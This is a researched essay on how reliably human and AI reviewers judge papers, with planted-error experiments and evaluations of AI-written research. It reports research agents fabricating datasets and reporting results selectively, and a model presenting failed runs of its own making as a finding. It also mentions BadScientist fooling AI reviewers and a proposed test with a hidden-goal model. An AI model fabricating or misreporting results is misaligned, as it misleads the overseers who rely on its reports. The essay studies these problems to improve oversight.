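Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, assume that each review measures the paper's quality plus a random error. "Quality" means only whatever the reviews of a paper have in common. If quality has a variance of 1 across papers and the error has a variance of *v*, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper is 1 ÷ (1 + *v*). They estimate *v* from the public scores, accounting for reviewers having to choose from a few fixed levels.

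For the scores that reviewers gave before discussion, *v* rose from 2.73 at ICLR 2023 to 4.21 at ICLR 2027, whose reviews came out in autumn 2026. The correlation therefore fell every year, from 0.27 to 0.19. To estimate the effect on decisions, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers on these scores alone. With fresh reviewers, the simulated 2023 conference again accepted 56% of the papers it had accepted the first time, and the 2027 one accepted 47%. The simulated risk of rejection for a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

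In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion with a similar model. Huang used final scores from 2017 to 2025 to simulate two committees for each paper. With the number of reviewers that ICLR used, the simulated committees disagreed on about 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. Huang also tested the method against NeurIPS 2021. With four reviewers, it gave 21.9% disagreement, whereas the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that weren't withdrawn, so the method probably overstates how consistent review is.

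These results are mostly consistent. For the final scores of 2023 to 2025, both models give almost identical estimates of the noise, between 1.3 and 1.44, and neither paper finds a trend in it. The decline that Arbuzov and colleagues report is in the first-round scores, which Huang didn't study. Reviewers of the same paper now agree less in their first-round scores, but their final scores are about as close together as before.

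Withdrawals make the trend harder to see. Authors mostly withdraw papers with low scores, which two committees would probably have agreed to reject, and the share of papers withdrawn rose to a quarter by 2025. Leaving out withdrawn papers therefore makes disagreement appear to grow even if reviewers haven't changed. In Huang's simulation with two reviewers per committee, disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year without the withdrawn papers. With them, it rose by 0.21 points a year, too little to distinguish from no change. Arbuzov and colleagues counted withdrawn papers wherever the records included their scores, so withdrawals can't explain most of the first-round decline.

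Changes to the scoring scale also can't explain the fall in the first-round correlation from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.22 in 2025, because ICLR used the same six levels in all three years. ICLR changed the values in 2026 and reduced the scale to four levels in 2027. The model accounts for the number of levels but not for reviewers using a new scale differently, so the estimates for those two years are less certain. The 2027 scores also come from early in the discussion period, when some reviewers may already have changed theirs. The scale in Huang's series changed in 2020 and 2022, which could have created or hidden a trend of this size.

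Agreement fell because the scores of different papers moved closer together. Between 2023 and 2025, the variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, because fewer papers got clearly high scores. The variance among scores for the same paper also fell slightly, from 2.27 to 2.05, so the drop in agreement isn't evidence that reviewers became more careless. If papers had stayed as far apart as in 2023, agreement would have improved a little. We can't tell from the scores whether the papers really became more alike or reviewers became reluctant to give high marks.

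In the simulated 2027 conference, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% fell by 5.4 percentage points from the year before. Noisier reviews caused only 0.7 points of that drop. The rest came from having about three reviews per paper instead of four and from the coarser scoring scale, which left many papers tied at the acceptance threshold.

### What discussion does to agreement

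Scores from the same committee get closer after discussion and rebuttals. On the 2025 ICLR papers that authors didn't withdraw, the correlation between two recorded scores for the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Reviewers may have learned something about the paper, or they may have deferred to each other.

If discussion brings out facts about a paper, two committees that discuss it separately should agree more afterwards. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it.

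Grant panels show an even bigger contrast. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report results from mock panels using Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement within panels was 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, slightly worse than chance. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Arbuzov and colleagues, studied 65 medical grant proposals and found a kappa of 0.23 between two panels, whether they used the scores after discussion or the average of the reviewers' own scores.

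Discussion between reviewers could make decisions worse. Suppose three reviewers give a paper 8, 8 and 3, and only the one who gave it a 3 noticed that the test questions were in the training data. If the others persuade that reviewer to raise the score to 8, the committee loses the only score that reflected the problem. At ICLR 2025, reviewers raised 30% of scores and lowered 1.5%. When one score was well below a paper's others, the reviewer raised it about half the time. The conference accepted 53% of the papers whose low score was raised, compared with 19% of those whose low score stayed.

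Many of those low scores may have been mistakes that the authors corrected. To see what would happen if none were, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated score changes that depended only on where each score started relative to the others. In the simulation, agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. Agreement can therefore rise while selection gets worse. The simulation doesn't show that this happened at ICLR, because it assumes that nobody learned anything from the rebuttals.

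The reviewers' first scores and their reasons for them are therefore worth keeping in alignment work. These scores are the only independent assessments, and a developer that sees only the agreed verdict can't tell whether the reviewers agreed from the start.

### Adding more reviewers

The usual remedy for noisy judgements is to average more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of an average of *k* reviews, if *r* is the correlation between two single reviews:

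R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

*R* is also the expected correlation between the averages of two separate panels of that size. With the 2027 ICLR figure of *r* = 0.19, *R* for three reviewers is 0.57 ÷ 1.38 ≈ 0.41. The table compares this with the journal average of 0.34.

| Reviewers | Reliability if r = 0.19 | Reliability if r = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
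| 10 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 39 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Each extra reviewer adds less reliability than the one before. At the ICLR figure, a reliability of 0.9 takes about 39 reviewers, which might be possible for a single decision about deploying a model but not for every paper that agents write. The same formula fits the NIH estimates well. A reliability of 0.2 from three reviewers implies about 0.08 for one, and from there twelve reviewers give 0.5.

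The formula assumes that reviewers make independent errors, so a mistake they share counts as agreement about the paper. Suppose that half of what ICLR reviewers have in common is the paper's actual soundness, and the other half is an unrelated shared taste, for instance for confident writing. (The half is invented, since nobody has measured it.) Soundness then accounts for *R* × 0.5 of the variation in average scores, which is 21% for three reviewers and 45% for 39. Adding reviewers can never raise that share above 50%, but it keeps moving *R* closer to 1, which makes the panel look more trustworthy.

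Reviewers in the NIH data may have had such a shared taste, since they agreed most when rating the quality of the investigator. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting past grants and publications. Anyone can do that consistently, but the counts may not predict good research.

Human reviewers of automated research could easily take a similar shortcut, such as judging a paper by how thorough its write-up looks. Adding more reviewers also won't help with an error that is visible only in the agent's logs.

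Some researchers think high agreement is a bad sign. Bornmann and colleagues quote Bailar's view that too much agreement suggests that the reviewers are too similar and some are redundant. Disagreement between reviewers with different specialities is useful if the editor follows up each objection, but much less so if the editor averages the scores.

### Alignment papers

None of these studies reported reviewer agreement separately for alignment or AI safety work, and Arbuzov and colleagues' long survey of earlier agreement studies doesn't list one that did. The samples probably included some safety papers, since NeurIPS and ICLR publish them.

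Alignment reviewers probably agree with each other about as little as reviewers in other fields do. Agreement is low in machine learning, medicine and the social sciences, and a younger field with less settled standards is unlikely to do much better. Agreement might be even lower on fuzzy questions, if the NIH results for significance are a guide.

Reviewers should agree more easily on correctness alone than on the conference scores, which combine it with novelty, importance and clarity. A developer deciding whether to rely on a result may care mostly about correctness. Agreement may also be higher when the same few specialists read everything in their area. Bornmann and colleagues describe a grant scheme that tried this with about four readers per proposal and reached a reliability of 0.88, although that figure is for ratings of the researchers, not the proposals. In a field as small as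 alignment, the specialists could also agree because they share teachers, colleagues and assumptions.

A developer could measure how consistently reviewers judge its agents' papers by sending a sample to two independent groups of reviewers and asking each for separate scores on correctness and importance. Duplicating a tenth of the submissions at NeurIPS 2021 added about 10% to the reviewers' work.

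## Tests with planted errors

A study of agreement between two committees can't reveal a flaw that both miss. To count the flaws reviewers miss, an experimenter has to know where they are, and one way is to plant them. The experimenter changes a formula, a method or a conclusion in a paper so that the paper no longer supports its claim, sends it to reviewers, and counts how many of the planted errors each reviewer's report mentions.

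Planting errors lets experimenters measure the detection rate and see which kinds of error reviewers miss and whether they all miss the same ones. False alarms are harder to count, because the original paper may contain errors the experimenter doesn't know about. When a reviewer objects to something nobody planted, an expert has to work out whether the objection is right.

### Medical journals

Most of the evidence on human reviewers comes from medicine. In 1998 Baxt and colleagues wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, with ten major and thirteen minor deliberate errors, and sent it to all the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusion. The same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal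 had already accepted. The 221 reviewers who reported on it mentioned an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports measurably changed this number.

Schroter and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, to find out whether training helps reviewers. They put nine major errors into each of three reports of randomised trials. They invited 607 reviewers, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3.0 major errors, depending on the paper, or about 30% of the total, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

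*What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports that training gave reviewers in the *BMJ* trial a small, temporary improvement. Those who worked through a self-taught package found more errors afterwards and rejected more papers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled this trial with three others that tested training, mentoring or feedback from editors, and found no effect on the quality of reports. The results varied a lot between trials, so a particular kind of training could still work.

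Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent just under two hours on a paper, with or without training, and found less than a third of the serious errors. If judging research were much easier than producing it, as Leike argues, one might expect a few hours to be enough to find most of them.

However, a reviewer who has found three fatal errors has little reason to look for the other six. Of the reviewers who gave Baxt's team a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted revisions and only 15 wanted to accept it. Most of them therefore reached a reasonable verdict even though they had missed most of the errors. The number of errors found matters more when a paper has only one serious flaw, or when a developer plans to rely on everything in it.

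### One flaw and 79 reviews

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies peer review, tested whether reviewers at a leading machine learning conference would catch a single planted error. Shah described the design of the test, which ran between 2022 and 2024, at *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review*, an evening session at NeurIPS 2025. The team wrote a paper and made three variants of it, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. The errors were in the main text, so reviewers didn't need to read the appendix to find them. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which Shah co-wrote, reports that only one of the 79 reviews produced by the conference's ordinary process identified the flaw.

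*Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), a student newspaper article about another of Shah's talks, reports that 54 of the other reviewers made no comment on the erroneous part and 19 thought it was sound. These figures don't add up to 79, and the article links them to the most blatant of the three errors, so they are only approximate. If they are roughly right, reviewers who missed the error more often said nothing about the flawed passage than examined and defended it. Some of the silent reviewers may have checked it and found nothing to say, but it seems more likely that most didn't check.

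Shah calls generalisability an important limitation. The 79 reviews are good evidence about these three errors, but three errors in one paper are a tiny sample of what can go wrong in machine learning. The *BMJ* reviewers may have done better because reviewers of randomised trials can look for violations of well-known rules, and there is no similar list of rules for a new theoretical claim.

### Several reviewers and a shared blind spot

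A paper usually has more than one reviewer, and a flaw may only need to be visible to one of them. If each of *k* reviewers finds a given flaw with probability *p*, and they do so independently, the chance that at least one finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of a paper's three reviewers independently finds the flaw with probability *p* = 0.3, roughly the *BMJ* rate, all three miss it with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so at least one finds it 66% of the time. With *p* = 1/79, at least one would find it about 4% of the time.

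But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose everyone in the field misses the same half of all flaws, perhaps because they all learned the same bad habit, and each reviewer independently finds any given flaw in the other half with probability 0.6. One reviewer still finds 30% of flaws, but three reviewers find only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 47%, and no number of reviewers will find more than half.

| Reviewers | Flaws found if reviewers are independent | Flaws found if half are invisible to everyone |
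|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

The average detection rate can be the same whether reviewers miss the same errors or different ones, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to add reviewers or look for different ones. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter can record which errors each reviewer caught. In all three papers, the *BMJ* reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other major error, so some errors were easier to find than others.

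The chance that an editor acts on the flaw is below 66%, because the reviewer who found it still has to convince the editor, possibly against two other reviewers who liked the paper.

### The same test on AI reviewers

Researchers can test an AI reviewer for a few dollars, so experiments on AI now far outnumber those on people. In an early experiment, *ReviewerGPT?* (2023), Liu and Shah wrote 13 short computer science papers with one error each. In seven of them, GPT-4 found the error in at least one of nine attempts. The other six didn't contain a complete proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 couldn't find a wrong step and would have needed to know from elsewhere that the claim was false. GPT-4 also read Shah's three conference papers. It always found one error, found a second only sometimes and only when someone steered it, and never found the third.

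Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested models on full-length papers in *FLAWS*. They used AI models to insert errors into papers accepted by ICML, another large machine learning conference, and kept 713 altered versions in which the error undermined a key claim. Each tested model listed the passages most likely to contain a major error. The best one, GPT 5, had the planted error in its top ten 39.1% of the time and in its top three 19.2% of the time. The tested models are now more than a year old and well behind the current ones.

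Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested newer models and two commercial reviewing tools on them. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found the fewest, 30. All the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times turned up no extra errors, but adding a different system often turned up more. This suggests that each model misses mostly the same errors each time, and that other models miss only some of those.

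The eleven systems in Litvak's comparison share some blind spots. If they had missed errors independently at their individual rates, all eleven would have missed about one error in 6,500. In fact they all missed seven out of 100. In all seven cases, Litvak had deleted something from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. In one case, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures and exclusions. No system flagged the possibility that the authors had tried other measures and left them out. This blind spot is a problem for reviewing automated research, because an agent that reports only its best run also leaves a gap in the paper and no visible mistake.

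Litvak did not count false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, to find its 71 errors. Many of the other comments could be right, since nobody checked the original papers for flaws. But at two minutes per comment, a person would need over an hour and a half to check the comments on each paper, nearly as long as the *BMJ* reviewers took to write a whole review. Litvak and Claude also created the planted errors together and only spot-checked them, so a few of the 100 may not be errors.

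When a paper contains several planted errors, an obvious one might distract the reviewer from a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark that includes astrophysics papers, tested for this effect by planting four errors in each copy of a paper, at three levels of severity. AI reviewers found 47% of errors when the worst of the other three was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant, differences that could be due to chance. People may behave differently, since they get tired and can stop once they have found enough to reject a paper.

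The percentages in all these studies depend heavily on how difficult the experimenter made the errors. The models found almost all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak made harder ones. The 71% found by AI and the 30% found by people therefore don't show what share of the errors each would find in a typical paper. A fair comparison needs people and AI to review the same altered papers, as in Shah's test, but with far more than three errors and with current models. The AAAI conference also built a benchmark for its own AI reviewer for the trial described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

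### Flaws in the design of an experiment

Some errors, such as a wrong formula, are errors whatever the paper is about. But the flaws that matter most in alignment research are often in the experiment's design, so the experiment may not support the claim even if each step is correct. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tried to plant such design flaws because they wanted to know whether models could help automate alignment research.

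Researchers used AI to reconstruct experiment plans from highly rated machine learning papers, and then to make a copy of each plan with one methodological flaw. The plans were about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed only 2% of the text. In some copies the method under test got more tuning than the method it was compared with, and in others information from the test set leaked into training. One category, "measurement mismatch", covers metrics that don't measure what the claim is about, even when computed correctly.

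Models saw the original plan and its flawed copy side by side and had to pick the sounder one. They got credit only if they chose correctly in both presentation orders, which a model guessing at random would do 25% of the time. Claude Opus 5 got 77.9% of the 1,858 pairs right. But a reviewer rarely has a sound version to compare with. When Opus 5 had to score each plan separately, it gave the original the higher score only 68.8% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

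The models often identified the flaw but still chose the flawed plan, for instance because it followed common practice in the field or described its procedure in more detail. Accuracy rose when Ebadian and colleagues told the models that one plan contained a flaw, and rose again when they named the type of flaw. Liu and Shah had similarly found that GPT-4 gave much more useful answers to specific questions than to a request for a review. This would be worth testing in people, since asking a reviewer "does this metric measure deception?" might find more errors than asking for a score out of ten.

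Ebadian and colleagues also asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check whether the planted flaws were real. The checkers judged 166 of 210 items valid. After adjusting for the large number of items in the sample that the best models had failed, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the benchmark is valid. The checkers accepted only 66% of the items that three of the strongest models had all failed, so some of the models' apparent mistakes are probably faults in the test. Each item had only one checker, who saw a description of the intended flaw before giving a final verdict, so the 86% might be too high.

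When the checkers rejected an item, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the method but thought the new version was a legitimate alternative or a trade-off. An experimenter who changes a plus sign to a minus sign knows the result is wrong, but when the planted error is a questionable choice of baseline, the answer key is an expert judgement that another expert may not accept.

### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

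Researchers can also look for errors that nobody planted. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 published papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and the journal TMLR. They limited it to objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in proofs and text that contradicts a table. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Bianchi and colleagues examined 316 of these themselves, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, or 83%. Independent experts might have confirmed fewer.

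All 60 papers had passed peer review with these mistakes. Most of the mistakes were minor, but the experts judged 86 of the 263 potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or its interpretation, or seriously confuse a reader. The rate in a typical paper is lower, because Bianchi and colleagues chose the 60 from papers in which the checker had already flagged something substantive. The audit also doesn't measure how many mistakes the reviewers caught, because the authors would have corrected those before publication.

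To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, the average published paper contains about 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 6.5 objective mistakes.

The detection rate for planted errors might overstate or understate how often reviewers catch real ones. A planted error is usually a small edit to a correct part of a paper, and the rest of the paper may still contradict it. When authors make a mistake themselves, they tend to build on it, so the paper stays consistent. Real errors in submitted papers have also survived the authors' own checks, which should make them harder to find. On the other hand, experimenters often reject planted errors for being too easy to find, while careless authors leave many easy errors in their papers.

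*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the real reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. This is a little worse than the 30% of planted errors that reviewers found at the *BMJ*, but the comparison is rough because a missing detail in a report is often less serious than the errors Schroter's team planted.

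The detection rate also depends on the mix of errors. A reviewer who finds 90% of wrong calculations and 20% of omissions would detect 55% of the errors on a test with equal numbers of each, but 27% of the errors in real papers if those contain nine omissions for every wrong calculation. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows the real mix in psychology papers, and there is no reason to think anyone knows it for alignment papers.

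### Errors made by agents

Agents can produce papers that are internally consistent but wrong. In the NeurIPS session, Shah reported tests of Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research and write it up. Both sometimes made up datasets and reported the results as if they came from the original ones, and both reported results selectively. A reviewer would struggle to detect this from the paper alone, because no sentence in it looks wrong.

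*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports an audit by Luo and colleagues, who collected natural and deliberately induced failures of two such systems. Audits of the manuscripts alone were right 53.7% of the time, on a balanced set where guessing would give about 50%. Adding materials from the research process raised accuracy to 81.5%. Editing only the text of a paper can't measure how often reviewers miss errors of this sort, so it would be better to plant a bug in the agent's code, rerun the experiment and let the agent write up the results. One group of reviewers could then see only the paper, and another could see the code and logs too.

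Planted errors also come from someone who usually wants a fair test, while an agent whose training rewarded approval may have learned to make weak work look convincing. The same survey mentions BadScientist, a project whose most successful tactics got AI reviewers to accept up to 82% of its fabricated papers. Human reviewers might have been harder to fool.

None of these experiments gave human reviewers alignment papers with planted flaws. This would be easy for some alignment work. For instance, an experimenter could add test questions to the training data in a study on honesty, and experts would agree that this is an error. A measure that doesn't track the property of interest is much harder to plant. Ebadian and colleagues could create measurement mismatches because they started from published experiments with reasonable metrics. There is no accepted measure of whether a model is scheming,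 so an experimenter who replaces one questionable measure with another hasn't clearly made the paper worse.

Researchers might avoid this problem by planting the fault in the model. They could train a model to pursue a hidden goal, run a safety evaluation that fails to detect it, and ask reviewers whether the write-up shows that the model is safe. The researchers would then know the right answer, even if experts disagreed about the evaluation. But a goal trained in deliberately may be easier or harder to detect than one that arose by accident, so a good detection rate on this test would leave some doubt about real cases.

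## Expert judgements of research written by AI

Unlike a paper with planted errors, a study that an AI system has written from scratch has no list of known errors to check reviewers' findings against. Researchers have therefore asked experts to judge such studies, and their judgements vary a lot with how much of the work they saw and how well they knew the subject.

### Blind review of AI-written papers

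In early 2025 the Japanese AI company Sakana tested whether a paper written entirely by AI could pass peer review. It used The AI Scientist-v2, one of the two systems that Shah tested, which by default uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write code. Sakana chose three of the system's papers and sent them to an ICLR workshop that received 43 submissions. The reviewers knew that a few submissions came from AI, but not which ones. According to *XScientist* (2026), the workshop accepted one of the three, with scores of 6, 6 and 7 out of 10, and Sakana withdrew it before publication, as it had agreed to do.

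Sakana's staff judged the papers more harshly than the reviewers did. They found citation errors, such as crediting a well-known type of neural network from 1997 to a 2016 textbook, and decided that none of the three papers was good enough for ICLR's main conference, which usually accepts a much smaller share of submissions than workshops do. People had picked the three papers, so one acceptance in three isn't the system's success rate.

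A stronger venue soon accepted a paper from Zochi, a system built by the company Intology. The paper described an automated way to get language models to break their safety rules, and it appeared in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. However, people helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and took part in the rebuttal.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that such acceptances are weak evidence. Papers are now easy to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only those accepted. Conferences also don't expect reviewers to check everything. NeurIPS, for example, tells them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line.

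Reviewers who know that an AI wrote the paper have not been especially impressed either. In a test of Agent Laboratory, volunteer PhD researchers rated the experiments in 15 papers. The average was 2.6 out of 5 when the system ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 2.9 with o1-preview and 3.2 with o1-mini. These models are long out of date, so the scores don't show what agents can do now.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

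A review of a finished paper judges the idea, the experiments and the writing together. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, evaluated ideas on their own. They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to write one proposal each, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style so that reviewers couldn't easily guess who had written them.

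In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts gave AI proposals an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and human ones 4.84. A second set of AI proposals, picked by hand from the model's output by one of the researchers, averaged 5.81. The experts thought the AI proposals slightly less feasible than the human ones.

The experts also agreed very little. Si and colleagues split each proposal's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups would put it in the top quarter or the bottom quarter. The groups agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same calculation gives 66% for NeurIPS 2021 paper reviews, so proposals seem even harder to judge consistently than papers.

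In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to each carry out one of the proposals, 24 from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures. With only 43 projects, this reversal is weak evidence that the human ideas were better, but the evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell further is much stronger.

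Poor execution by agents can't explain the larger fall, because people carried out both kinds of idea. The reason is probably that someone reading a proposal has to guess whether it will work, and the AI proposals sounded more likely to. This fits the prediction that experts think better of AI work on a first reading than after a closer look. Choosing among agents' proposals by expert ratings alone would therefore be risky for an alignment team, and a small pilot experiment might be more informative. But both studies used ideas from a single 2024 model, and a current model's proposals might hold up much better when carried out.

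Someone who reads one proposal at a time also can't tell whether the rest are nearly the same. In the 2024 study, Claude generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, and only about 200 of them were distinct. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study, found that models without step-by-step reasoning also kept producing a narrow range of similar ideas. In that study, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings of ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

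AI can still produce something new. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes mathematicians organising to extract a readable proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis from a computer-checked proof that AI produced and nobody yet understands.

### Reviewers who had already answered the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who knew the problem better than a conference reviewer could. They found two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public, gave an agent each paper's research question, and asked the original authors to review what the agent wrote. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credit.

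One of the questions, from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is close to alignment. It concerns the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control them. The other is about detecting when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble those it was trained on. The authors gave the agent's papers 2 (reject) and 1 (strong reject) out of 6, and were confident in both verdicts.

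The reviewers had some praise for the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and presented the failures as findings. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

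These reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own answers and were co-authors of the evaluation, so they might have been too hard on an agent that took a different route. Reviews by another AI suggest that any such bias didn't matter much. Each agent could send its draft to this AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF and never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds. It made many of the same criticisms as the human reviewers, but listed the fatal ones among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both papers were bad, so these reviews don't show whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

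The team also read the logs and code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. This is mildly reassuring about the agents' honesty, though it comes from only two projects. In the personas project, the agent also found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it misbehave more widely, which Kirgis and colleagues considered potentially interesting. A reviewer who gave only an overall score would have rejected that result along with the rest of the work.

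OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. But both models predate the autumn's releases, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. A repeat with current models could give different results, and Kirgis and colleagues plan a repeat with somewhat newer models.

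### Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the tasks as ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results against the criteria it applies to employees, and the graders presumably knew that models had done the work.

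Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Someone has to find the third that is wrong before the rest can be used. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that a 65% average is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

One of the faults would be easy to miss in a finished paper. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who opened the run records would see why the runs had failed, but someone reading only the write-up might find the result surprising and interesting.

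*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, in which, again, none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so careful graders can see differences that benchmarks miss. Two Claude models met the contractor standard when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble telling which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any plan to have agents grade their own research.

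Models are becoming good enough to do some of these tasks. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the group now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

### Conferences and platforms for AI-written papers

Most journals and conferences don't allow AI authors, so researchers have set up places that do. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* describes Agents4Science, a virtual conference in October 2025 that took papers from any field as long as AI had done most of the work. AI systems reviewed the papers, as did some human reviewers, who knew that AI had done most of the work. When a paper got both kinds of review, the AI reviewers usually scored it higher, by about a point on average.

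Min Min Fong, an economist at Berkeley, worked with AI on a study of car towing for the conference. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the AI sped up the computing but kept using the wrong date for the start of San Francisco's new towing fees. Fong knew the right date, but a reviewer from outside the project would have had no particular reason to check it.

The largest experiment of this kind is *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work, while people supplied the hardware, budgets and topics. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents produced more rigorous research than people but far fewer new concepts.

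The comparison behind that headline used two Gemini models as raters rather than human experts (Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). They rated 202 of the agents' papers against matched human preprints, with author names removed. On a 10-point scale, they scored the agents' papers 2.01 points higher on rigour and 0.39 lower on novelty. The raters saw only the text, so they could judge how rigorous a paper looked but not whether its experiments had happened as described. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories were not significantly different from the human ones.

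The study's other comparison is easier to interpret because it counted what the papers contained. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (training a model on new material without making it forget the old) with 166 papers on the subject from major conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. But the true gap is probably smaller, because conferences had already selected the human papers and not the agents' studies.

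Newer platforms leave most of the checking to AI agents or the human author. MoltJournal, which Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam started in November 2026, lets agents submit, review and revise papers. Agents earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor finds adequate. GenRxiv, an archive for preprints that AI has written or helped to write, asks the human author to confirm that they have checked the work for accuracy, but doesn't ask what the AI did.

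### The paper alone and the full record

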